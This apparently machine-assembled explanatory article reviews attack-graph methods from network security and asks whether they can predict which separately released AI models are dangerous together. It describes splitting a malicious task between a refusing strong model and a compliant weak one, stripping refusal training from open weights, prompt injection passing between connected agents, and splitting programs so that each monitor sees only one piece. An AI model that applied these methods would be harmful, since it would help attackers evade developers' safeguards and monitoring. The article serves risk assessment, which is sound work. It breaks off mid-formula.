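# Using attack graphs to assess the risk of combining separately released AI tools

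## Why tools that are safe alone may be unsafe together

An attack graph is a diagram, usually generated by software, that shows the steps an attacker could take to reach a goal and what each step requires. Security analysts have used them since the 1990s to study computer networks, where an intruder can often combine several small weaknesses into a serious break-in. Researchers have since applied them to artificial intelligence (AI). Developers test their own AI models before release, for instance to learn whether a model would help someone break into computers, but an attacker can use models from several developers together. It is an open question whether attack graphs can predict which AI models and services become dangerous in combination when different developers have released them and judged each one safe.

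Tools that are safe alone can be unsafe together, much like a lost door key and an envelope with the owner's home address on it. Someone who finds only the key doesn't know which door it fits, and someone who finds only the envelope can't open the door, but a thief who has both can walk in. Inspecting the key more closely would not reveal the danger, because the danger depends on what else the owner has dropped.

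Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) made the same point about AI in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. Developers train their most capable models to refuse malicious requests. Less capable models often comply, but they fail at difficult work. Many malicious tasks can be split into a part that is hard but harmless and a part that is easy but malicious. An attacker can give the hard part to the strong model and the easy part to the weak one. In the paper's experiments, this usually worked much better than using either model alone.

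### Models, agents and the tests that developers run

An AI model is a trained program that turns an input, such as a written request, into an output, such as text, computer code or an image. What it has learned is stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, which lets them watch for abuse and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it in private and alter it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced models, depending on the ability in question, and linked powerful open-weight models to many incidents of misuse.

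Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Anyone who has the weights can undo much of it with some further training. The "weak but willing" model in the argument above is therefore easy to obtain, and with a gap of a year or less it may not be very weak.

An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task, for example by searching the web, sending email or running code. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and lets it take many steps. The model and scaffold often come from different sources. *ClawSafety* (2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in one scaffold, OpenClaw, changing only which model the scaffold called. So an agent can combine separately released parts even before an attacker is involved.

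A single-model evaluation tests what one AI model can do or will agree to do, with or without tools. Testing an agent still counts if the agent uses only one model. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have public policies on how they assess individual models for misuse.

### Tool combinations and exploit chains

People who worry about AI tools being dangerous together may have either of two situations in mind, and the two are easy to confuse.

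In a tool combination, an attacker uses several AI models or services for different parts of one task. The services don't need to be connected, because the attacker can copy the output of one into a request to the next. Jones and colleagues model this as a series of turns. At each turn, the attacker reviews everything produced so far, picks a model, writes a request and adds the answer to the earlier results. The attacker doesn't have to bypass any model's safeguards. The strong model does only harmless work and never produces a malicious output, so they conclude that even a perfectly well-behaved model can contribute to harm.

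An exploit chain is an attack that depends on weaknesses in connected software. Each exploit uses a weakness to make software do something its owner did not intend, and the chain uses one weakness to reach the next. In *ATAG*, Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025) studied such chains in two applications built from several agents, a trip planner and an automatic email responder. An attacker may be able to hide instructions in text that one agent reads, which is called prompt injection. Because that agent's output becomes another agent's input, the attack can spread even if the attacker only ever reaches one agent directly. It can end in stolen data or false information for the user.

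The owner of a system that contains an exploit chain can try to prevent the harm by listing the components, looking for weaknesses and cutting a connection. Repairing one weakness may be enough to break the chain. A tool combination has no such owner. The company behind the strong model sees an innocent request, the weak model may be running on the attacker's own computer, and there may be no bug to repair in either model. A single attack can also involve both an exploit chain and a tool combination. For example, someone could use several AI services to prepare an attack that then travels through a victim's connected agents.

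### Where attack graphs come from

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by lines, called edges. A graph of the lost key example could have one node for having the key, one for knowing the address and one for being inside the house, with edges running from the first two to the third. A precondition is something that must already be true before an attacker can take a step. Having the key and knowing the address are preconditions of walking in, and the attacker needs both.

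Analysts draw attack graphs in different ways. *Graph Models for Cybersecurity* (Wachter, 2023) compares 70 varieties. In some, nodes represent conditions and edges represent the attacker's actions, while others do the reverse. The underlying idea is fairly constant, though. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing) describes the graph as representing all paths through a system that end with the intruder achieving their goal.

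Wachter traces the literature to 1994, when Marc Dacier and Yves Deswarte published a related diagram, the privilege graph. Phillips and Swiler, two researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, introduced the term "attack graph" in 1998 in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*. The security scanners of the time checked each machine against a list of known problems. Phillips and Swiler objected that this missed linked attacks, which could do more harm than individual ones. Engineers already had fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to its possible causes, but a fault tree could not represent an intruder who tries repeatedly, or who moves between machines and returns to the original one to start in another direction with higher privileges.

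In their design, software would assemble the graph by matching three inputs against one another. Attack templates described generic steps and the conditions each one needed. A configuration file described the network. An attacker profile listed what the assumed attacker started with, such as skill, money or an automated toolkit.

People continued to draw attack graphs by hand for some years. Sheyner and Wing's *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs* reproduces one from a Sandia red team (a group of specialists who play the attacker) and describes the typical result as covering a whiteboard from wall to wall and floor to ceiling. In *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* (2002), Sheyner, Haines, Jha and colleagues judged hand-drawing impractical for graphs of more than a hundred nodes. They generated the graphs automatically with model checking, a technique that searches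 the states a modelled system can enter for any that violate a stated rule.

Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005) made attack graph analysis faster with *MulVAL*, a program that derives attacks from logical rules. Once it had the data, it could analyse a network of thousands of machines in seconds. MulVAL is still in use. Gandhi and colleagues extended it to cover AI agents, and *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) used AI to draft the rules for a MulVAL-style analysis of web applications.

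Analysts also need common names for the steps. A standard source is ATT&CK, a public catalogue of tactics and techniques seen in real attacks, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. MITRE has a similar catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems. These catalogues list possible steps, but to build an attack graph from them, analysts still have to work out what each step needs and which other steps could provide it.

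### One graph, two kinds of evidence

The definition of an attack graph is not limited to computer networks. Sheyner and Wing wrote that the system under attack could be almost anything, such as a city under siege or an electrical grid. Spera (2026) carries this breadth over to AI in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. The basic unit in Spera's framework is a capability, which may be an AI model, a software service, a tool or even a process that a human helps with. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) restates the framework in Datalog, the logical language in which MulVAL's rules are written. In theory, then, one graph could include both an AI service that the attacker rents and a server that the attacker breaks into.

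In Phillips and Swiler's scheme, however, the AI services that an attacker can call on would belong in the attacker profile, alongside the toolkit and access to a supercomputer, while connected agents would belong in the configuration file. Analysts can check much of a configuration, but an attacker profile is mostly an assumption. MulVAL, for example, takes its facts from scanners on each machine, firewall settings and public databases of known bugs.

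Preconditions are also harder to assess for AI models than for networks. Many network preconditions either hold or do not; for example, a machine either accepts outside connections on a given channel or refuses them. Whether one model's draft is good enough for another model to finish the job is a matter of degree. It can depend on how the attacker words the request, and it changes as better models come out. Jones and colleagues urged developers to keep testing combinations for as long as a model is in use, because any new release could create a new risk.

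Even strong evidence that attack graphs forecast intrusions into office networks would therefore be weak evidence that they work for combinations of AI tools, because a scanner can supply most of the facts about a network and no comparable scanner exists for tool combinations. Applications built from agents fall somewhere in between. Gandhi and colleagues could see how the agents in an application were connected, but they found no standard database of weaknesses in language models and had to start one themselves. The experiments with combined models are good evidence that the danger is real, but they provide little evidence about whether attack graphs help assess it, because the researchers chose which models to pair and how to split the work without using a graph.

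### What would count as a prediction

"Predict" has a limited meaning in network security. Sommestad and Sandström, who tested MulVAL's practical usefulness, use it for working out which privileges an attacker could gain through a multi-step attack. It doesn't include forecasting who will attack or when. A successful prediction about AI tools wouldn't need to include that either, but it would have to name the particular tools and the harmful result before anyone had seen that combination in use.

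There is some reason to think a graph could do this, since Phillips and Swiler observed that templates made from known steps can combine into descriptions of new attacks. But the steps themselves must already be in the model, so a search will miss any attack that depends on a step nobody has entered. Sheyner and Wing describe their automatically generated graphs as exhaustive, but that guarantee covers only the modelled network. For simplicity, their model left out routine traffic and any repairs an administrator might make during the attack. A model of AI tools would have to leave out far more, and its makers would know less about what they were omitting.

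The danger must also come from the combination. If one of the named tools can reach the harmful goal by itself, a single-model evaluation should have caught it, and the graph adds nothing. The graph also adds nothing if the attacker never needed the tools. Jones and colleagues therefore assume a limited attacker, since a person who can already produce the malicious output will appear to succeed with any set of models.

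A false negative is an attack that the method classified as impossible but that succeeded, and a false positive is one that it classified as possible but that failed in the test. A method could avoid every false negative by flagging every combination as dangerous, but nobody could act on the result. Fifty AI tools make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Suppose ten of the pairs are dangerous, and a method flags all ten but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would issue about 71 warnings, of which roughly one in seven would be right. A developer might accept that for pairs, but for groups of three, the same 5% would mean close to a thousand false alarms.

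Neither kind of error is easy to measure. A false negative shows up only when someone tries a combination the method cleared, so a fair test has to include those as well as the flagged ones. An attack that fails in a test may fail only because the testers had less skill or patience than a real attacker would.

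## How an attack graph is built, searched and given probabilities

### From facts and rules to an attack

MulVAL is the easiest attack graph program to follow from start to finish. Ou and colleagues wrote its input as facts and rules. A fact describes one thing about the network, such as which program a machine runs or which machines outsiders can contact through the firewall. A rule has the form "if all these things hold, then this holds too".

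One rule covers attacks on programs that accept connections over a network. Its main preconditions are that the program has a known bug, the bug lets a remote attacker take the program over, the program is running on the machine in question, and the attacker can reach it. If all the preconditions hold (an AND condition), the attacker can run code on that machine with the program's privileges. The rule has blanks for the bug, the program and the machine, and MulVAL fills them in with every set of facts that fits. A newly reported bug therefore adds to the facts but usually doesn't require changing the rules. Ou and colleagues needed fewer than 400 lines of rules to describe attacks on Linux machines.

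The conclusion of one rule can be a precondition of another. An attacker who can run code on one machine can send traffic to any machine that the first one may contact. An attacker who runs code under someone's account can change that person's files. If some of those files are programs, the attacker can replace them with doctored versions and wait for someone to run one.

MulVAL keeps applying the rules, adding each conclusion to the facts, until nothing new appears. The result, called the closure, is everything the attacker could reach from the starting facts. MulVAL then compares the closure with a policy, which is the administrator's list of who may read or change which data. Any access in the closure that the policy doesn't allow is a violation.

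### A network of three machines

Ou and colleagues illustrate the method with a small network. Outsiders on the internet can contact only the web server, which can contact a file server. The file server stores the organisation's web pages and the programs that employees use. The employees' workstation loads these programs from the file server and holds a confidential project plan. Suppose the web server and the file server each have one bug of the kind described above, and the workstation has none.

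The derivation starts with an attacker on the internet. The firewall lets internet traffic through to the web server, whose bug lets the attacker run code there. The web server is allowed to contact the file server, so the attacker can now reach that too, and the second bug gives the attacker full control of it. The attacker can then alter the programs stored on the file server. When an employee starts an altered program on the workstation, the attacker can run code there and read the plan.

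A scanner that looked only at the workstation would find nothing wrong. The danger comes from two bugs on other machines, a firewall setting and the ordinary practice of keeping shared programs in one place. Ou and colleagues proposed removing it without repairing either bug, by moving the web pages onto the web server and blocking traffic from the outer part of the network to the inner part. They changed MulVAL's input facts to match, ran it again and found no violation.

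The same reasoning can clear a component that looks bad by itself. The scanner found four known bugs on the workstations of a real network with about 700 users, but only one led to a violation. An attacker could exploit the other three only after getting onto a workstation, and the administrators trusted everyone who had an account. They repaired the one bug and avoided restarting machines that had been running for months.

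### The graph as a record of reasons

The original MulVAL could determine that an attack was possible and list the paths one at a time. The list could become enormous, as it did on a real network of only 20 machines. Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006), in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, solved this by making the program record the rule, its conclusion and the facts that met its preconditions each time a rule succeeded. These records are joined to form the attack graph.

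The graph has a node for each fact and a node for each use of a rule. A rule node is an AND condition, so it requires all the facts that lead into it. A node for a derived fact is an OR condition because any one of several steps can produce that fact. Facts from the original input sit at the ends of the graph because no rule in the model derives them.

In the 2006 version of the three-machine example, a careless sharing setting also lets anyone in control of the web server change the files on the file server. "The attacker can change files on the file server" is now an OR condition with two rule nodes under it, one for the file server's bug and one for the setting. Repairing only that bug does not stop the attacker, who can still use the setting. Both routes pass through the web server, though, so repairing the web server's bug blocks them both, which a list of bugs ranked by severity would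 not show.

AND and OR conditions are older than MulVAL. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) traces them to the threat logic trees that Weiss proposed in 1991, drawing on the fault trees used in safety engineering. MulVAL uses the same logic but builds the diagram from data.

### Whole-system states and single conditions

In the graphs that Sheyner and his co-workers generated by model checking, each node represents the state of the entire system at one moment, including every connection, every vulnerability and every privilege the attacker holds. An edge is an action that changes one state into another. In MulVAL's graphs, a node represents only a single condition, such as "the attacker controls the web server".

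The number of snapshots grows exponentially with the number of conditions. Twenty conditions that can each be true or false allow just over a million states of the system, while a graph of single conditions needs only twenty nodes for them, plus the rule nodes. If an attacker can take ten unrelated steps in any order, a state graph also contains a separate path for each of the more than 3.6 million possible orders, even though they all end in the same state. Ou and colleagues tried Sheyner's program on a network of 10 machines with five vulnerabilities each. It took about 15 minutes and produced a graph with 10 million edges.

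State graphs do have the advantage of showing how an attack unfolds step by step, whereas condition graphs show why it is possible. For instance, Sheyner and Wing's model marks each of the attacker's actions as detectable or stealthy, so an analyst can check whether the attacker could reach the goal without setting off an alarm. Questions about timing and order are also easier to express in a state graph than in a condition graph.

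Condition graphs stay small because their designers assume that attackers never lose anything they have gained. Wang, Singhal and Jajodia call this the monotonicity assumption in *Measuring the Overall Security of Network Configurations Using Attack Graphs*. It makes the order of steps irrelevant, since an attacker who takes over machine A and then machine B gains the same things as one who takes over B first. Once the program has derived a fact, that fact stays true, so the program never needs to recheck it.

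The monotonicity assumption isn't strictly true, because an attack may crash the program it targets, and an administrator who notices an intruder can shut them out. Ou, Boyer and McQueen argued that this matters little, because almost every attack results from some fact about how the network is set up, and the graph can capture that fact without tracking everything the attacker gains and loses. That is a fair defence if the owner of a network wants to know what to repair, but it is less convincing for AI services that companies run on their own servers. A company can close an attacker's account halfway through a task, and the graph would still count the attack as possible, so its errors would lean towards false positives.

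### How large the graphs can get

Ou, Boyer and McQueen showed that MulVAL's work grows roughly with the square of the number of machines, because its most demanding rule considers every pair of machines that might contact each other. This fits the measurements in the original 2005 paper, where doubling the network from 1,000 to 2,000 machines raised the analysis time about fourfold, from 3.85 to 15.8 seconds. In 2006, the team produced complete attack graphs for 1,000 machines that could all contact one another, but doing so nearly filled their computer's 1 gigabyte of memory.

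The largest published tests from that period were of another program, NetSPA. Lippmann, Ingols and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating and Strengthening Enterprise Network Security Using Attack Graphs*, tried it on three real networks, the largest with 3,400 machines, and on simulated networks with more than 40,000. On the real networks, NetSPA identified a small number of machines that outside attackers would need as stepping stones, so administrators should repair those first.

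These results are two decades old, and computers have improved greatly since. A catalogue of several thousand AI models and services would be no larger than networks that researchers could analyse in 2005, so computing power is unlikely to limit the method. A fast analysis can still be inaccurate, and Sommestad and Sandström later tested MulVAL's accuracy.

An owner may want to find the smallest set of attacker actions to block so that no path to the goal remains. This is much harder than finding the closure. Sheyner and Wing point out that the problem is NP-complete, meaning no known method is both exact and fast on every large case, so they settle for approximate answers.

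Another slow search is similar to finding which harmless-looking components are dangerous together. Ou and colleagues used MulVAL to check whether a network would stay secure if its programs had bugs that nobody had yet reported. For 1,000 machines running 20 kinds of program, it took 12 seconds to try a bug in each program in turn and 273 seconds to try bugs in every pair of programs. Larger groups would take far longer.

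### Adding probabilities

So far, every attack has been either possible or impossible. To rank possible attacks, analysts give each step a probability and combine the probabilities along the graph. Matthews, Mace and colleagues (2020), in *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs*, set out the usual formulas. For an AND condition, the chance of success is the chance that the step works once its preconditions are in place, multiplied by the chance of each precondition:

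P(AND) = p × P₁ × P₂ × …

For an OR condition, it is easier to work out the chance that every alternative fails and subtract that from one:

P(OR) = 1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × …

Longer chains are more likely to fail because every step must succeed. An attack of three steps that succeed with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 has a 0.06 chance of working. Repeated tries raise that chance because only one of them has to succeed. If an attacker makes ten independent tries at the whole chain, the probability that all of them fail is 0.94 to the tenth power, or about 0.54, so the probability that at least one succeeds is about 0.46.

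The result depends on whether the tries are independent. If the attack failed because the target doesn't have the bug in question, the next nine tries will fail too, so the chance of success in ten tries is still 0.06. Tries with an AI model may be only partly independent. A model can give different answers to the same request, so a second try can succeed where the first failed, unless the task is beyond the model's ability.

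Alternative routes raise the same difficulty. Suppose an attacker has two routes, each with a 0.3 probability of working. If they are independent, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.51. If they always succeed or fail together, it is still only 0.3. Two plans that rely on the same AI service would be close to this second case, since both would fail if the company closed the account.

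Most real cases fall between these extremes, as the three-machine network shows. Suppose the attacker takes the web server with a probability of 0.5, and each of the two ways to tamper with the file server then works with a probability of 0.6. Each complete route has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the OR formula gives 0.51, as before. But both routes start with taking the web server, so if that step fails, both fail. Counting the shared step once gives the correct probability, 0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.42. The simple formulas overestimate the probability because they count that step twice.

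### Bayesian attack graphs

A Bayesian network is a standard way to handle shared causes. It is a diagram of uncertain conditions in which each node has a table giving its probability for every combination of states of the nodes that feed into it. Software can use these tables to calculate the probability of any condition, accounting for what different routes have in common. An attack graph with such tables is called a Bayesian attack graph. Analysts can also update the graph during an attack. If an alarm suggests that someone has broken into the web server, the analyst sets that node to "true" and recalculates the danger to everything beyond it.

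A standard Bayesian network cannot contain cycles, which are paths that follow the arrows from a node back to itself. MulVAL's graphs routinely contain them. Matthews and colleagues give the example of an office network in which an attacker can break into a workstation by luring an employee to a malicious website, then move on to the web server. The attacker can also start with the web server, plant something harmful on the organisation's own site and compromise the workstation that way. The probability that each machine is compromised then depends on the probability for the other.

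Cycles cause no problems when an analyst only needs to know whether something is possible, because MulVAL stores what it has already derived and doesn't derive it again. To calculate probabilities, analysts usually broke the cycle by deleting an edge. Deleting any edge in this cycle would be a mistake, because either machine can be compromised first. Matthews and colleagues instead left the graph intact and wrote a calculation that detects when it has returned to a node and stops there. They tested it on artificial graphs of up to 15,000 nodes, equivalent to at least 750 machines with five vulnerabilities each.

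Some shared causes do not appear in the graph, so no calculation on it can allow for them. Zhang, Ou and colleagues ran into this in *An empirical study of a vulnerability metric aggregation method*, when they scored working servers at Kansas State University. One server with 67 vulnerabilities in four applications scored 0.99, and another with only four vulnerabilities in two applications scored 0.89. The system administrator explained that an attacker who doesn't understand an application will probably fail to exploit any of its vulnerabilities, so ten vulnerabilities in one application are less dangerous than one in each of ten applications. When the team grouped the vulnerabilities by application, the scores fell to 0.98 and 0.73.

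Treating steps as independent can also make an attack look harder than it is. If an exploit works with a probability of 0.6 and the attacker needs it on two machines in a row, multiplying gives 0.36. But an attacker who has managed it once almost certainly can again, so Zhang and colleagues put the true figure close to 0.6. The problem would be severe for a chain of AI-assisted steps, because a model that can do one part of a job is more likely to be able to do a similar part. Multiplying the probabilities would therefore understate the risk.

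Even the corrected scores were too high. Most of the remaining bugs worked only if someone opened a file or a web page on the server. People rarely do that on servers, but the team had given it a probability of 0.8 in every case. The team also calculated the scores as if there were an attacker who knew the whole network and tried everything, so 0.73 is the chance that such an attacker would succeed, not the chance that a break-in will happen.

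Other researchers avoid probabilities or rely on them less. Wang and colleagues give each exploit a difficulty score and combine the scores like resistances in an electrical circuit, so steps in a row add up and alternative routes lower the total. In their example, the easiest route has a difficulty of 13, but harder routes bring the difficulty for the whole network down to 11.9. In *Structured but Fragile*, Malacaria and Zhang (2026) count only the most promising path, assuming that the attacker will find it. By that measure, two routes with a risk of 0.3 each give a total risk of 0.3, whether or not they are independent. This avoids the problem of shared causes, but closing the second-best route does not lower the measured risk.

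These methods only combine the estimates they are given. Kordy and colleagues note that costs or times are fairly simple to combine up a tree, while probabilities require further assumptions, such as that all the basic steps are independent. For networks, analysts can at least start from CVSS, a public scoring system that rates, among other things, how hard each known bug is to exploit. Those ratings were not designed as probabilities, so Zhang and colleagues had to choose how to convert them.

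### Who supplies the facts and the rules

Lippmann and colleagues first worked on algorithms, then found that system administrators wouldn't let them test a tool that required a lot of typing, so they redesigned NetSPA to import nearly everything it needed. MulVAL's designers made a similar choice, though they left more to the administrator.

| What the program needs to know | Source in MulVAL | Source in NetSPA |
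|---|---|---|
| Known bugs on each machine | Scanner | Scanner |
| What each bug lets an attacker do | Public database | Public databases and scanner data, with optional expert analysis |
| Which machines can contact which | Firewall management tool | Firewall settings, plus the network layout from the administrator |
| What needs protecting | Administrator | Administrator, optional |

In MulVAL's test case of 2,000 machines, the scanner and the firewall tool would supply about five-sixths of the input. The administrator would supply the rest, mostly a list of where data was stored.

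The public bug databases lacked some of the information needed to build attack graphs. The one that MulVAL used recorded whether a bug could leak or corrupt information, but not which information, so Ou and colleagues left such bugs out. Their rules covered 84% of the Red Hat Linux bugs in the catalogue that the scanner used. Lippmann and colleagues found inconsistencies and gaps in the databases they examined and assumed the worst case, that an attacker will exploit any bug within reach. They had some evidence for this assumption, because about 70% of the bugs announced in the first half of 2004 were easy to exploit, and for those that required someone to write attack code, the code appeared after six days on average.

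A worst-case rule is sensible when most reachable bugs are exploitable. For AI tools, it would mean assuming that any model that might complete a step will do so, which would flag far too many combinations to act on.

People have to write the rules, so the rules reflect what those people know. MulVAL has a rule about network file sharing because administrators told its designers that file sharing had played a part in many intrusions. When Gandhi and colleagues extended MulVAL to AI agents, they had to add rules for attacks its designers had never heard of. Lippmann and colleagues warned that an attacker could use a finished attack graph as a blueprint. They advised making the graph on site, in a physically protected area, preferably on a computer with no network connection. A developer who wanted to share a graph of dangerous AI combinations with other developers would face the same problem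 on a larger scale.

### Graphs drawn with the help of language models

Much of the work is writing rules and collecting facts, so researchers have begun using language models for these tasks. Four studies from 2026 tested this in different ways.

*Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* kept MulVAL and used language models only to help write the rules. People then checked that the web-related rules made sense. On 54 web security exercises, the system always produced at least one graph that reached the attacker's goal, with a median time of about 25 seconds. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because a set of rules that leads everywhere would also reach the goal every time. A better measure is the share of each exercise's real kinds of weakness that appeared in the graphs. This averaged 53.7%, and was 100% in 28 of the exercises. On average, 83.9% of the paths had nothing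 to do with the real weaknesses.

In the other three studies, language models drew the graph themselves. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, gave a model the logs of five security exercises and compared its graphs with those of two outside experts. Between 70% and 90% of the nodes matched, and the model worked at least 60 times faster. The graphs had only 6 to 15 nodes, so a few nodes in each did not match, but a single missing node can remove the only path to a goal. Matching nodes also doesn't show that the edges agree, or that the model can tell an AND condition from an OR condition. The logs described attacks that someone had already carried out, so the study tested how well the model summarises attacks rather than how well it predicts them.

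Malacaria and Zhang tested how well four language models could reconstruct attack graphs from partial information. They built seven graphs by hand, each with 6 to 30 nodes, from well-documented types of attack. They always told the models how many nodes and edges to draw. In the easiest version, the models also received a full description of the scenario and a list of possible defences, and in the hardest, only the names of the defences. The same four models then marked all 112 reconstructions. With less information, the average mark for faithfulness to the original fell from 7.57 to 6.03 out of 10. The mark for how realistic and coherent the attack looked fell less, from 9.11 to 8.54.

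The gap between those two marks shows a risk of making graphs this way. With little to go on, the models still drew attacks that looked convincing, but they were less often the right ones. An analyst without the original for comparison would see only that the attacks looked convincing. The marks may also be unreliable. In another experiment, Malacaria and Zhang had the same models judge sets of defences, and labelling a poor set "optimal" raised its average mark from between "very bad" and "bad" to between "average" and "good".

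*GARAGE* (Pi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test of prediction. The team took four attacks that researchers had demonstrated on real cars and asked eight language models to work out each one from a description of the car's electronics. The models could consult a library of attacks and known bugs, but the team removed the attack being tested from it and hid the car's make and model. Each model tried each case ten times, producing 320 graphs in total. A language model marked these against graphs that the team had built by hand from the published reports, counting every step after the first wrong one as a failure.

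The three models that companies offer only as a service averaged 59.0 out of 100, and the five open-weight models averaged 39.2. Average scores varied greatly between cars, from 66.4 for a BMW to 33.9 for a Jeep whose reference graph depended on details peculiar to that vehicle. Accuracy also varied between the steps of an attack. The models identified the way in correctly, or partly correctly, in 95% of cases and the final effect on the car in almost 99%, but they identified the step in which the attacker first gets code to run in only 15% and the step of communicating with the compromised system in 32.5%. It is fairly easy to guess that an attack starts with a wireless connection and ends with control of the brakes. The steps in the middle are harder to guess because they have preconditions that depend on the particular system, and attack graphs are meant to check those preconditions.

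The test was also not fully blind, because all four attacks were public knowledge and a model might still recognise a car with its name hidden. When Pi and colleagues removed the library, the scores changed by less than 1.2 points, which suggests that the models were relying mainly on what they had learned in training. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which did the marking, was also one of the eight models tested and scored highest. On the other hand, all eight models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better at the difficult middle steps.

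## The formal argument that safe capabilities do not add up to a safe whole

AND conditions make it unreliable to check tools one at a time. A tool that supplies half of what a dangerous step needs will look harmless in a test, and the other half may be in another company's product. In March 2026, Spera formalized this as a theorem about AI systems. The theorem is correct, and its proof needs only three nodes. But it doesn't identify which tools are dangerous together, and some of Spera's related claims are wrong.

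### Capabilities, rules and closure

Spera draws each capability as a node. A rule connects a set of inputs to one or more outputs, and it fires only when every input is present. Mathematicians call such a rule a hyperedge, because an ordinary edge joins only two nodes, and they call the diagram a directed hypergraph. Closure works as it does in MulVAL, except that the analyst starts with a set of capabilities instead of facts about a network.

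Spera's example is a system for booking a trip to Paris, with twelve capabilities and eight rules. It starts with two capabilities, interpreting the customer's request and retrieving the customer's profile. Computing the closure takes five rounds.

| Round | Inputs already present | What they unlock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request interpreter | Flight search, hotel search, visa check |
| 2 | Customer profile, flight search, hotel search | Price optimisation |
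| 3 | Price optimisation, visa check | Flight booking |
| 3 | Price optimisation | Hotel booking |
| 4 | Flight booking, hotel booking | Itinerary |
| 4 | Flight booking | Travel insurance |
| 4 | Hotel booking | Local activities |
| 5 | Flight booking, hotel booking, travel insurance | Discounted bundle |

After the fifth round, no rule has anything left to add, and the closure contains all twelve capabilities.

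The system reaches far fewer capabilities if it starts with only one of the two. The request interpreter alone unlocks only the two searches and the visa check, because price optimisation also needs the profile. Its closure therefore has four capabilities. The profile alone unlocks nothing, so its closure has one. The two closures contain five capabilities in total, compared with twelve when the system starts with both.

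The analyst marks some capabilities as forbidden. A set of capabilities is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. An unsafe set is minimal if removing any one member would make it safe. If the analyst forbade flight bookings in this example, the request interpreter and the profile would each be safe alone, but together they would form a minimal unsafe set. The full set of twelve would also be unsafe, but not minimal, because it could lose most of its members and still book flights.

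### The three-node proof

The proof uses three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is the forbidden one. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together produce f. Writing cl for closure:

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

The first two sets are safe and their union is not, which completes the proof.

The argument depends on the AND condition, which lets a rule require several capabilities at once. If every rule had a single input, an analyst could trace any forbidden result back, one rule at a time, to a single starting capability. That capability would have to come from one of the two sets, so that set would already be unsafe, and checking each set separately would be enough.

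Checking each capability separately is not enough when there are AND conditions, however careful the checks are. A second system could have the same three capabilities but no rule combining u₁ and u₂. A tester who examines u₁ alone and u₂ alone would get the same results in both systems, though only the one with the rule is dangerous. The tester could reject every capability that might be harmful in combination with another, but that would rule out many useful tools.

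If a combination is safe, however, so is every part of it. Spera proved this for capabilities, and *Runaway Reaction* (2026) contains a similar theorem for skills, which are add-ons that give an agent new abilities. Tests of single models are therefore still necessary. If a closure shows that a large collection of tools is safe, every smaller collection drawn from it is safe too.

That shortcut works only because nothing in the framework can make a system safer. *Capability Safety as Datalog*, Spera's follow-up, proves that the framework cannot represent any danger that goes away when the system gains a capability. A content filter therefore can't be a node. If it were, any system that is safe with the filter would also count as safe without it.

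The problem remains if rules work only some of the time. Suppose the rule joining u₁ and u₂ succeeds with probability 0.3, and the analyst accepts any risk up to 0.1. Each capability alone carries no risk, but the pair carries a risk of 0.3, which exceeds the limit. Spera shows that the same happens for any limit below the rule's probability.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches the same conclusion using computer programs instead of capabilities. It considers a dangerous program split into pieces. If one agent runs all the pieces, its monitor can see everything, and the difficulty is working out what the pieces do together. If different agents run them, each monitor sees only its own agent's piece. A monitor that could read every agent's activity would face only the first problem, but the agents may belong to different parties, each with its own safety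 measures. Developers whose models are used in a tool combination can usually monitor only their own model's part.

### An old idea in a new setting

Spera calls the theorem the first formal proof of this result for combined capabilities, but acknowledges that much of the background is old. Spera and MulVAL both use the kind of rule that logicians call a Horn clause. Spera describes the link to Horn clauses as classical and cites 1976 work by van Emden and Kowalski, who showed that applying such rules repeatedly finds everything that follows from them. Spera also notes that researchers in formal methods have studied the safety of combined systems for decades. *Capability Safety as Datalog* goes further and treats the result as a general property of systems with AND rules.

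The idea also appeared in computer security. Spera objects that an ordinary graph needs artificial extra nodes to express an AND condition. The attack graphs that Ou, Boyer and McQueen generated in 2006 have such nodes, one for each use of a rule, and the nodes cause no difficulty. Spera's survey of related work covers several kinds of planning and verification but not attack graphs.

An analyst who already uses attack graphs would therefore learn little from the theorem. It is more useful as a short, checkable answer to a developer who argues that a system must be safe because each of its parts has passed a test.

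### Who supplies the rules

The proof starts from a rule, already written down, that u₁ and u₂ together produce f. For a real pair of AI tools, that rule is usually unknown. A computer can find the danger almost instantly once an analyst has written the rule, but if the analyst leaves it out, the closure will show the pair as safe, which is a false negative.

Spera considers an attacker who can add rules to a system, and finds that one new rule is enough to make the system unsafe if the rule's inputs are reachable and its output is forbidden. The system is equally unsafe if the rule existed all along and the analyst missed it.

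Spera's answer is to learn the rules from records of what systems have done. A formula gives a number of records that would be enough, where n is the number of capabilities, k is the largest number of inputs a rule can have, ε is the acceptable error rate and δ is the acceptable chance of doing worse than that:

records = (n²ᵏ + ln(1/δ)) / ε

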